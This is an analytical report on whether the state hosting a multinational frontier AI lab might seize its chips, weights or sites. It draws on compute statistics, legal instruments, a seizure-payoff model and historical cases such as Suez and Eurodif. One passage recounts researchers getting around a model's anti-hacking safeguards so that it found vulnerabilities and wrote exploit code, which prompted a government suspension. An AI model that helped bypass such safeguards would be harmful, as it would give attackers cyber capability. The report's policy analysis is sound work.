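# Host-country seizure risk and where a joint AI lab puts its compute

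## What a joint AI lab is and why its host country matters

A joint AI lab is a project in which several states together fund, govern and use frontier AI development, meaning work on the largest and most capable models of the day. So far, such labs have only been proposed. The case for one starts with cost, because a single leading data center now takes tens of billions of dollars to build, which few governments would spend alone. But only the host state, where the data center stands, controls the police, courts and army there. The other members could pay for most of the data center and still lose it to a seizure, which is any act, lawful or not, by which a state takes control of the lab's assets against the other members' will.

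### Proposed forms

The best-known model for a joint AI lab is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the comparison on funding, because governments pooled money for CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER, which all needed more capital than universities and even some countries could provide. The label covers both a cluster that lends computing time to researchers and a lab that trains its own frontier models. A host country would have far more reason to take over the lab.

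Another template is Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, is a rough draft of such a body for AI. States would buy shares in the project, vote in proportion to their shares and hire AI companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the draft defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sketches a similar partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would move frontier training into heavily secured facilities.

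Mid-sized economies could also set up a joint lab without the United States or China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call these countries bridge powers and argue that by pooling chips, researchers and data they could build models at or near the frontier, which none of them could sustain alone. No member of such a partnership would be far more powerful than the others, but it would start with much less hardware than one that included the United States or China.

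### What the members would be paying for

Most of the money goes into compute, which means specialized chips and the data centers and power that run them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites by satellite, defines an AI data center as a cluster of nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that run specialized AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. The chips are mostly graphics processors from Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so members who lost their chips would have to wait behind other buyers for replacements.

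The chips are useless for large-scale training unless a fast network connects them. Training splits one enormous calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Sastry and colleagues note that developers therefore usually put the chips in large data centers, to reduce the losses from communication. This is awkward for a joint lab, because building one large site for efficiency puts all its compute in a single host country.

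The chips rely on transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment. Disabling any of these can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The site also needs engineers to keep it running, and it holds software and training data.

It also holds the trained AI model, which consists of a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model performs well. The weights are the end product of all the spending, and they fit on a few storage drives. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

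Training is the expensive, one-off part. According to Belfield, it takes months on a large fraction of a company's computing power. Everyday use, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to answer requests, and developers can run many copies at once to serve many people. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training does not. That is why states would pool the training and could leave much of the everyday use to each member.

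Inference also works better close to the user, because delay matters, while Brookings describes training as far less dependent on location. A joint lab is therefore freer to choose where it trains, and can choose a site for its security. The distinction has limits, though, because developers use a lot of inference in their own research, and the same data center can run experiments, train models and serve users. A host that took over a training site would usually also get a site that could run the finished model.

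### Size, cost and power

Analysts compare the capacity of AI data centers in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest known AI data center in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Two other sites for comparison are New Carlisle in Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, and Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China.

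| Site | Capacity (H100 equivalents) | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (November 2026) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | roughly $47 billion |
| New Carlisle (October 2026) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| Horinger (November 2026) | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion |

The figures for the Indiana and Inner Mongolia sites come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Huawei Horinger*. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site's cost at $35.8 billion at 946 megawatts (MW), or about $38 million per MW, and the table extrapolates the current cost by applying that rate to the site's present size. "IT power" is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone; cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. All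 these numbers are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

These figures will also date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the biggest site it tracks for 2028, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (spring 2025) extrapolated the growth it had observed and projected that the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9,000 MW.

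Growth at this pace makes a lost site hard to replace. At New Carlisle, Amazon took about 16 months to get from the first land clearing in February 2024 to the first working buildings. If the seven-month doubling holds, the largest site in the world grows about fivefold in that time. Even if members who lost a frontier data center had the money and chips to start rebuilding it at once, the replacement would no longer be at the frontier when it was finished.

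### Where the world's compute stands

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The estimate draws on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. An often repeated count from May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, but it covered large computing clusters rather than chip deliveries, so comparing the two doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

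Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. That figure is close to the American share by location only by coincidence, because companies own and rent chips well outside their home countries. A site at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100 equivalents by April 2026. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 owns a data center meant for OpenAI, which Epoch AI projects will have two million H100 equivalents by the start of 2028. Location matters more than legal ownership for seizure risk, because the host can send people into a data center even if a foreign owner can sue.

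These shares narrow the choice of host a good deal. If the United States joins, it is the likely host unless the members arrange otherwise, because most of the hardware is already there. Forethought's draft puts half of the project's data centers in the United States, partly to make the project more attractive to the US government and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries and the supply is easier to expand than in many places.

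If the United States stays out, the members have to build their own compute. Abecassis and colleagues count on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 amount to 278,000 H100 equivalents. If the gigafactories used chips of the same generation, the five together would have about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, a little less than Colossus 2 has now. Abecassis and colleagues also advise the partnership to use as little compute as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership, because renting it deepens the dependence the project is meant to end.

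### The fear, and why a particle accelerator does not raise it

Forethought's draft includes safeguards for the case in which the US "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". Until the model is finished, the host needs its partners' money, chips and researchers. Afterwards it needs them much less, and what it could seize is at its most valuable. The draft requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions such as releasing the weights, but a host that has seized the data centres can make those decisions without a vote.

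After a seizure, the partners might also have no other frontier project to fall back on. Under the same draft, members ban all frontier training outside the project to slow the race and keep dangerous work in one place. Those are good reasons, but the ban makes a seizure much worse. Sastry and colleagues see a similar problem with any CERN for AI. In the worst case, they warn, centralizing AI in one organization raises the risk that an oppressive or illegitimate government ends up with a monopoly on it.

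The US government has begun to worry about the same problem from the investor's side. Brookings examines American plans for frontier data centers in the Gulf and finds that a host country has plenty of power even without sending soldiers. Its laws may compel an operator to disclose data or change how the site runs, and it gains leverage in any later dispute because the site would be so expensive to move.

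Few people worry much that Switzerland or France will seize CERN. The International Space Station and ITER both include the United States and Russia as partners, and CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, so rivals can evidently share an expensive scientific machine. These cases don't show whether rivals can share one that is worth stealing. A government that seized an accelerator would gain little, because it would have the equipment but the physicists would stop coming to work, and the results are already published in journals.

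An AI site is different, first, because its product can be copied. Sastry and colleagues call trained models non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use of them leaves as much for everyone else. If the other members hold copies of the weights, they still have the model after a host takes the weights, but they no longer control who runs it. The chips are like ordinary property, so the members lose whatever chips the host gains.

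The machines that trained the model can also run it the same day, with no further manufacturing. An obvious response is to keep the weights under very tight guard in a few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this approach but warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. Using fewer places also makes a joint lab depend more on each host, which starts out inside the security perimeter.

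The least certain part of the argument is whether the product would be decisive in a conflict. According to Brookings, a frontier site is unusual in how much value it concentrates and how quickly its loss could become a strategic disadvantage. Governments already treat lesser data centers as military objects. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud facilities in the Middle East, and Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. But Abecassis and colleagues noted in late 2025 that some freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in certain capabilities. If the lab's lead over outsiders were that short, stolen weights would lose much of their value within months, and the chips would be more worth seizing. The fear of seizure is strongest for a lab that is well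 ahead of everyone else, as Forethought wants its project to be.

### The safeguards on offer

Designers have proposed several ways to make a seizure less likely or less rewarding. They differ in how far they rely on the host's good faith. A treaty binds a host that cares about its word, while the technical measures are supposed to work on one that does not. The technical side is also the less mature: in 2024 Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through the chips themselves highly speculative and its robustness unproven. The main options are:

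- Choice of host: put the sites in states that have little to gain from seizing them, or much to lose.
- Legal guarantees: have the host promise by treaty not to enter, search or requisition the site, and to pay compensation if it does take it.
- Division of compute: spread the data centers so that no member gets a lead over the others by seizing those on its own soil.
- Shared keys: encrypt the weights and split the key, so that, say, six of nine members must agree before anyone can unlock them.
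- Cryptographic shared control: run the model as a joint computation among several members, none of whom ever holds the whole of it.
- Remote disabling: build chips or sites that stop working on a command from abroad, or when a regular permission from abroad fails to arrive.

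## Working out what a host could take and when it would want to

How much a safeguard helps depends on what the host wants. A host might want to use the assets itself, for example to finish a training run or to run the model for its military. It might only want to deny them to the other members, because it fears what they would do with the model. Or it might secretly copy the weights and let the project continue, so that the partners keep paying for a model the host can already run without them. Chips that can be disabled from abroad would stop a host from using them after a seizure. But they wouldn't prevent secret copying, and disabling them would help a host that only wants to deny them to the other members.

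### The assets one by one

The table assumes that the lab has no technical safeguards. Its times are rough estimates.

| Asset | How soon the host could use it | How long it stays valuable | What the host would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | At once | Decades | Spare transformers, turbines and cooling parts |
| Chips | Days with the operator's help, weeks or months without | A few years | Engineers, spare parts, firmware fixes |
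| Weights | Hours | Months, perhaps two years | Enough chips, and software to run the model |
| Staff | Only as far as they cooperate | As long as they stay | Their goodwill |
| Unpublished know-how | Weeks for code and records, longer for skills | About a year | People who understand it |

A host could use the building from the first day because the site usually draws on the national grid. It would mostly save time. Brookings notes that securing power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, which is still among the fastest countries to do so. But an empty building wouldn't give the host a lead in AI, so it would be unlikely to risk a break with its partners for the building alone.

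A host would gain more from seizing the chips. If it has physical control, it can usually do without the operator's passwords, because its engineers can wipe the machines and install their own software. They would lose any encrypted data but keep the hardware. Running thousands of chips as one machine takes practice, though, and parts keep failing. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 chips, and traced 220 of them to faulty chips or chip memory. Even if each of those 220 had meant a dead chip, which is pessimistic, the cluster would have lost only about 9% of its chips a year. So a host that couldn't get any new spare parts could probably keep most of a seized cluster running for several years by taking parts from broken machines. Firmware, the software built into chips and network switches, would keep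 working, but the host would miss later security fixes.

The chips would lose value faster from competition than from wear. If the largest site in the world keeps doubling in size every seven months, a cluster that was the largest when seized would be about 30% of the leader's size after one year and 9% after two, though it would still be a very large machine. The host could also move the chips. Brookings points out that chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while some other designs, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, are much harder to steal.

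The weights are the quickest thing to take, but they lose value over time. Egan (2025) estimates in *Global Compute and National Security* that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years an outsider could match the stolen model with an eighth of the original compute. The same trend makes seized chips more productive over time, provided the host's researchers keep up with new methods.

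Labs don't publish their know-how, which covers training recipes, failed experiments and many small tricks, but it leaks anyway. Egan recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's outputs or through conversations at parties. If know-how spreads that fast between rivals, a host whose citizens work in the joint lab will learn much of it without seizing anything.

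Staff are the one asset a host cannot really take, because it can keep foreign researchers in the country but can't force them to put effort into their research. The host's need for willing researchers protects the partners less once the model is finished, especially if the model can do research itself.

### Control without ownership

A host has several ways to take control without nationalizing anything:

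- Emergency requisition: many governments can take over private property in an emergency. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations for the requisition or confiscation of property, with or without compensation.
- The US Defense Production Act: the president can make companies accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use it to monopolize compute, which would amount to a ban on frontier training outside its own project. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.
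- Export controls: the host forbids the transfer of a technology to foreigners, including foreigners who are already in the country.
- Compelled access: an order to hand over data can come with a duty of secrecy, which suits a host that wants to copy the weights.
- Power cuts: the host disconnects the site from the grid, perhaps citing a shortage. This only achieves denial.
- Exit bans: the host stops named engineers from leaving the country. China has imposed such bans on foreign businesspeople.

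None of these needs a change of title, so a treaty that only forbids expropriation would leave most of them open.

### How the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models

In June 2026 the United States used export controls against a frontier AI developer within its borders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of such controls on a specific frontier model.

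Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for cyberdefense. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

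*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, likened the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic answered that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

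The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a certain export. Such a letter requires no public rule or comment period. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the letter had not required an interagency review either.

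The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's order covered all foreigners but cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a prompt over the internet exports the model, since the user never sees the weights or source code. A lawsuit filed on June 23, eleven days after Anthropic began complying, made a similar argument.

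On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models and computing capacity for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of the release, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option to reimpose the controls. So a shutdown of less than three weeks left the government with lasting influence over the company's next models.

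The United States did all this without sending anyone to a data center. A similar order could be worse for a joint lab. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it had to cut off Americans too, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry. That gave the government a reason to settle. A joint lab knows every employee's nationality and which government is behind every account, so its host could lock out the partners and keep the model running for itself.

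The partners' own copies of the weights are also at risk. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, much clearer than remote use of a model. If the partners are due to receive a copy when training ends, the host can block the shipment on firmer legal ground than Commerce had in June, so a copy helps only if it is already outside the host country when the dispute starts.

The episode is weaker evidence about outright seizure, because the order did not give the government the weights or the use of the models, and it was addressed to a company that meant to obey. The order still worried governments elsewhere. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch", according to Sobhan, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a strategic dilemma for every state that does not host a frontier developer.

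### Three states with a hold on one site

States other than the host can also interfere with a data center. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The operator's home state can therefore order the company to hand over data, refuse a customer or withdraw its engineers. The state that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to their use.

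Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure the operators' part. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, existing or planned, in 123 countries and representing $360 billion of investment. They recorded who runs each project, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. Since few projects' chip counts are public, they used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

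| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

US companies ran 27% of projects with reported AI uses and 56% of the investment in them. These figures are uncertain because a large share has no identified operator. Counting only investment with a known operator raises the American share to 75%, but that is probably too high, because well-known American cloud companies are easier to identify than small local ones. The data also predate most of the largest AI sites. Still, it seems safe to say that American companies often run the data centers other countries build at home. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement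 power and on whether the company cooperates.

A US rule on remote use of chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, tightened the supplier's control. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the party transferring them knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 0.05% of Colossus 2. The rule also covers later changes of use, even if the chips' holder had no part in the original sale.

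A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies with US headquarters. US export law generally treats a change of user inside a country as a transfer, so if Malaysia took over the chips at Nusajaya from their operator, the takeover would probably need a US license. The US could not physically stop the takeover, but it could refuse to license replacement chips and penalize companies that service the site.

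The chip supplier's government and the host can each use their leverage against the other. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, the analyst Sam Winter-Levy said of the data centers planned in the Gulf that Washington could retract or limit chip licenses, while the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn to Chinese providers or even try to seize the chips. A host that seized the chips would lose its supply of new ones.

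For a joint lab, much depends on whether the three holds belong to different states. If the United States hosts the lab, with an American operator and American-designed chips, it has all three. If a group of mid-sized economies builds a lab with Nvidia chips, a state outside the project has a hold on every site. The members are probably best off with a host that controls neither the operator nor the chip supply, since if it seized the site, it would have to run it against the wishes of both the operator and the chip supplier.

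### Why an early promise may not hold

Every candidate host has reason to promise good behavior at the start, and may well mean it, but its interests will change. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when one side will later have good reason to break a promise and nobody can stop it. The other side expects this and may refuse a deal that would have benefited both. An honest host suffers too, because it can't prove its honesty in advance, so it also has reason to accept safeguards that would bind a dishonest one.

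In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described a version of this problem that he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a mine exists, a foreign company can take its money elsewhere, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its money and the mine works, it can't leave. By then the government knows the mine is profitable and has learned something about running it, so the old terms seem too generous. The government asks for higher taxes, then a share of the ownership, and sometimes takes the whole mine.

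Data centers are exposed in much the same way. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host may change its rules on tax, energy, data or national security once the capital is committed and the asset can no longer be moved. Governments that now compete for AI investment with tax incentives and grid access also face public resistance to data centers and demands for national control over computing.

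A mine needs little from the foreign company once it is running, but a frontier lab constantly needs new chips and new ideas. This helps protect a joint lab, because the obsolescing bargain is usually weaker in industries where the foreign partner keeps supplying technology that the host can't get elsewhere. The members could strengthen this effect by delivering chips in batches rather than all at once. The protection ends when the host believes the next model will be good enough to make further deliveries unnecessary. Forethought worries about this moment, which may come with little warning to the partners because the host's own engineers also see the test results.

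### When seizure pays

A simple inequality shows how these pieces fit together. The host seizes the site if

p × V > B + r × R

V is what sole control would be worth to the host, compared with its present share, and p is the chance that the seizure works. On the other side, B is what the host would still have gained from continued cooperation. R is the harm to the host from retaliation by the partners, such as sanctions and lost chip supplies, and r is the chance that they retaliate.

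Suppose a site cost $40 billion, of which the partners paid $30 billion (all numbers here are invented). In a calm year, the host values the partners' share of the hardware at $30 billion and the freedom to use the model without a vote at another $10 billion. In a crisis, it believes that sole control of the model could decide a war, so it values that control at $200 billion instead of $10 billion. In both cases, there is an 80% chance of retaliation, which would cost the host $60 billion.

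| | Calm year | Crisis | Crisis with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of sole control (V) | $40 billion | $230 billion | $230 billion |
| Chance that seizure works (p) | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Expected gain (p × V) | $28 billion | $161 billion | $46 billion |
| Lost cooperation (B) | $25 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected retaliation (r × R) | $48 billion | $48 billion | $48 billion |
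| Expected loss | $73 billion | $53 billion | $53 billion |
| Does the host seize? | No | Yes | No |

Most of the change comes from V, which the members can do little about once a crisis has begun. To deter the host in the second column by threats alone, they would have to raise the expected retaliation from $48 billion to more than $156 billion. Lowering p, which is the purpose of the technical safeguards, looks more practical. But the margin in the last column is thin, and the host would seize the site if its chance of success were 24% instead of 20%.

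B can also fall if the host suspects that another member is about to seize the sites on that member's soil, a case the table leaves out. The host then expects little from further cooperation and may think it better to seize first than to wait. Two hosts that would both prefer to keep cooperating could each seize their sites out of fear that the other will.

Secret copying needs a separate calculation because the host bears the loss only if someone finds out. Suppose that in the calm year a private copy of the weights is worth the same $10 billion and the attempt has a 90% chance of working. The expected gain is $9 billion. If the partners have a 20% chance of detecting the copy and would then react as they would to a seizure, the expected loss is 20% of $73 billion, or about $15 billion, so the host doesn't copy the weights. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is only about $7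 billion, so the host copies them, even though it would not send in troops that year.

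## What past seizures of multinational assets show

No state has yet seized a frontier AI site from its partners, so the closest evidence comes from other valuable assets that one state could seize even though others owned all or part of them. In the six cases below, only Egypt openly made itself the new owner.

| Case | Owner | Taker and instrument | What the owner received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal Company, 1956 | British government (44%), mostly French private investors | Egypt, by a nationalization law | £E28.3 million (Egyptian pounds), in instalments due by 1964 |
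| Eurodif, from 1979 | Iran (about 10%, indirectly) | France, by a court freeze and refusal to deliver | About $1.6 billion, from 1986 on |
| Leased aircraft, 2022 | Foreign leasing companies | Russia, by an export ban | Settlements from 2023, insurance payments still in dispute |
| OneWeb satellites, 2022 | OneWeb, partly owned by the British government | Russia, by refusing to launch or return them | A $34.2 million credit from a supplier |
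| Reserves at Euroclear, 2022 | Russia's central bank | European Union, by sanctions | Nothing |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Wingtech, a Chinese company | Netherlands, by an emergency order and court measures | Nothing |

### The Suez Canal Company

The Suez Canal Company was Egyptian in law but had its head office in Paris. Its concession to run the canal was due to end in 1968, when the canal would have passed to Egypt anyway. On July 19, 1956, the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Britain soon did the same. A week later, President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced in a speech that Egypt would take the canal and use the tolls to build the dam. Egyptian teams had been told to listen for the name of the canal's builder, Ferdinand de Lesseps, as their signal, and they occupied the company's offices while Nasser was still speaking.

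Under Law No. 285, issued the same day, Egypt promised to pay the shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange, but only after it had received all the company's assets, including those abroad. The law also forbade employees to leave their jobs, with prison as the penalty.

Egypt kept the Suez Canal running after seizing it, though many people in London and Paris had expected it to fail. Ships need pilots to guide them through the canal, and only about 40 of the company's roughly 200 pilots were Egyptian. In mid-September 1956, most of the foreign pilots walked out together, with the company's encouragement. Egypt kept ships moving by making the remaining pilots work longer hours and hiring others from abroad. Traffic stopped only after Israel, Britain and France attacked that autumn and Egypt sank ships in the canal, blocking it until the spring of 1957.

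The attack failed because the United States opposed it and refused to support the British pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Partners who count on retaliation to deter a host should therefore ask whether a stronger state would stop them from retaliating.

Egypt and the Suez Canal Company settled on July 13, 1958, almost two years after the seizure, with the World Bank as mediator. Egypt agreed to pay £E28.3 million, then about $81 million, and the company kept its assets outside Egypt. Egypt had good reasons to settle, because it wanted foreign loans and Britain had frozen its sterling balances. In 1959 the World Bank lent Egypt $56.5 million to improve the canal.

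### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif is the closest of the six cases to a joint lab. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded it in 1973 to build a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon left, and Iran took over Sweden's share in 1975 through a holding company, Sofidif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran had an indirect stake of 10% and a right to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. It also lent $1 billion to build the plant.

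After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the shah's nuclear program and stopped paying Eurodif. Eurodif claimed damages for the lost orders, and in October 1979 it persuaded a Paris commercial court to freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan as security for the claim. When Iran later revived its nuclear program and wanted its share of the uranium, France refused to deliver any.

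France had no trouble running the plant alone, since Iran had contributed money and a customer but no technology. Iran kept its shares in the working plant but received nothing from it.

The dispute lasted twelve years and became linked to the kidnapping of French citizens in Lebanon by pro-Iranian groups. France repaid $330 million in November 1986 and another $300 million in December 1987, and the two governments settled the rest in December 1991. The total is usually put at about $1.6 billion. US consumer prices rose about two and a half times between 1975 and 1991, so even with interest Iran got back less in real terms than it had lent.

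France could say it was enforcing a contract that Iran had broken first. The host of a joint lab might similarly point to a late payment or a change of government to justify cutting off a member. Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, which matters for the proposed multinational enrichment plant in Iran.

### Leased aircraft in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Russian airlines were using more than 400 aircraft, worth almost $10 billion, that belonged to foreign leasing companies. EU sanctions required the companies to end the leases by March 28. They demanded the aircraft back, but on March 10 a Russian government decree, Resolution 311, banned the return of leased aircraft to foreign lessors, according to the law firm Vedder. So Russia used an export ban, as the United States did against Anthropic in 2026. A few days after the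 decree, Russia also passed a law that let its airlines register foreign aircraft in Russia.

Russian airlines have kept most of the aircraft flying. Western manufacturers stopped supplying parts, so the airlines bought them through intermediaries in other countries and stripped some aircraft to repair others. They carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, roughly as many as in 2021.

Few owners got their aircraft out of Russia. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher 2025), the English judgment in the main insurance case, notes that Dubai Aerospace Enterprise claimed for 22 aircraft and recovered three. It also cites an earlier ruling that lessors were very unlikely to get a fair trial in Russia, so they sued their own insurers in London.

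*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the High Court's press summary, describes a five-month trial over 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for over $4.5 billion. Much of the trial concerned who had caused the loss. The lessors could claim under their "all risks" cover if the Russian airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, but had to claim under their "war risks" cover if the Russian government was responsible. In June 2025, Mr Justice Butcher decided that Russia's export ban was the cause, which made the war-risk insurers liable.

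This was expensive for AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, whose war-risk cover was limited to $1.2 billion. Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026) reports that AerCap had sought roughly $2 billion under the all-risks clause and won just over $1 billion.

Even that is not final, because on March 31, 2026 the Court of Appeal let the war-risk insurers Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb appeal. According to the barristers' chambers 7KBW, the appeal covers whether the aircraft were a "total loss". Some insurers have paid and are trying to get money back from others. Corry (2026), in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*, reports that Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million and Fidelis had paid $240 million, and that on May 13 a judge rejected their attempt to recover around $340 million. Another trial, about insurance that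 the Russian airlines had arranged, began in October. According to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*, the reinsurers in that case argue that Russian law prevents the lessors from claiming directly.

Some money came sooner, when Russian insurers made deals that the Russian state helped to finance. In September 2023 AerCap received $645 million for 17 aircraft and five engines it had leased to Aeroflot. Russia had reason to pay because the deals gave its airlines clear title to the aircraft.

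Members of a joint lab could also buy insurance, but probably not enough to cover a seizure. The London case was one of the largest insurance disputes the city's courts have heard, and the Colossus 2 data center alone cost about ten times the sum insured in that case.

### OneWeb's satellites at Baikonur

OneWeb, a London satellite internet company, had bought launches on Russian Soyuz rockets through the French company Arianespace. Thirty-six of its satellites reached the Baikonur launch site on February 14, 2022, according to Glavkosmos' *A new batch of 36 OneWeb satellites arrives at Baikonur* (2022). Ten days later, Russia invaded Ukraine.

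The launch was due at the start of March. The Russian space agency Roscosmos demanded proof that the satellites would serve only civilian purposes, and the Russian government demanded that Britain sell its stake in OneWeb. SpaceNews reports that OneWeb's board refused the conditions and suspended all launches from Baikonur. The Russian news site www1.ru (2025) says that a Russian state commission cancelled the launch on March 4, after an unsatisfactory answer about civilian use. Russia then put the satellites into storage. Baikonur is in Kazakhstan, which was not a party to the dispute, but Russia leases and runs the site, and Kazakhstan's sovereignty over the land did not lead to the satellites' return.

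Roscosmos couldn't do much with the satellites, which need OneWeb's ground stations, software and radio frequencies, but keeping them denied them to OneWeb and gave Russia leverage over Britain. Roscosmos also kept the rockets, and Digital Watch's *OneWeb's Soyuz-2 launch vehicles repurposed by Roscosmos* reports that it planned to use them for other launches.

Arianespace held rocket stages and equipment that Russian staff had left at the European spaceport in French Guiana, and Russia wanted them back. According to Payload's *Roscosmos and Arianespace Consider Exchange*, the two companies discussed swapping them for OneWeb's satellites. But OneWeb's chief executive, quoted by the space writer David, had stopped expecting to get the satellites back.

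The satellites were worth about $50 million, according to DatacenterDynamics, but OneWeb's *Consolidated Financial Statements* record a loss of $229.2 million, which also covers the cancelled launches and part of the launch insurance. The following year, a supplier gave OneWeb a credit of $34.2 million and the company regained the use of assets worth $5.8 million, which together offset 17% of the loss.

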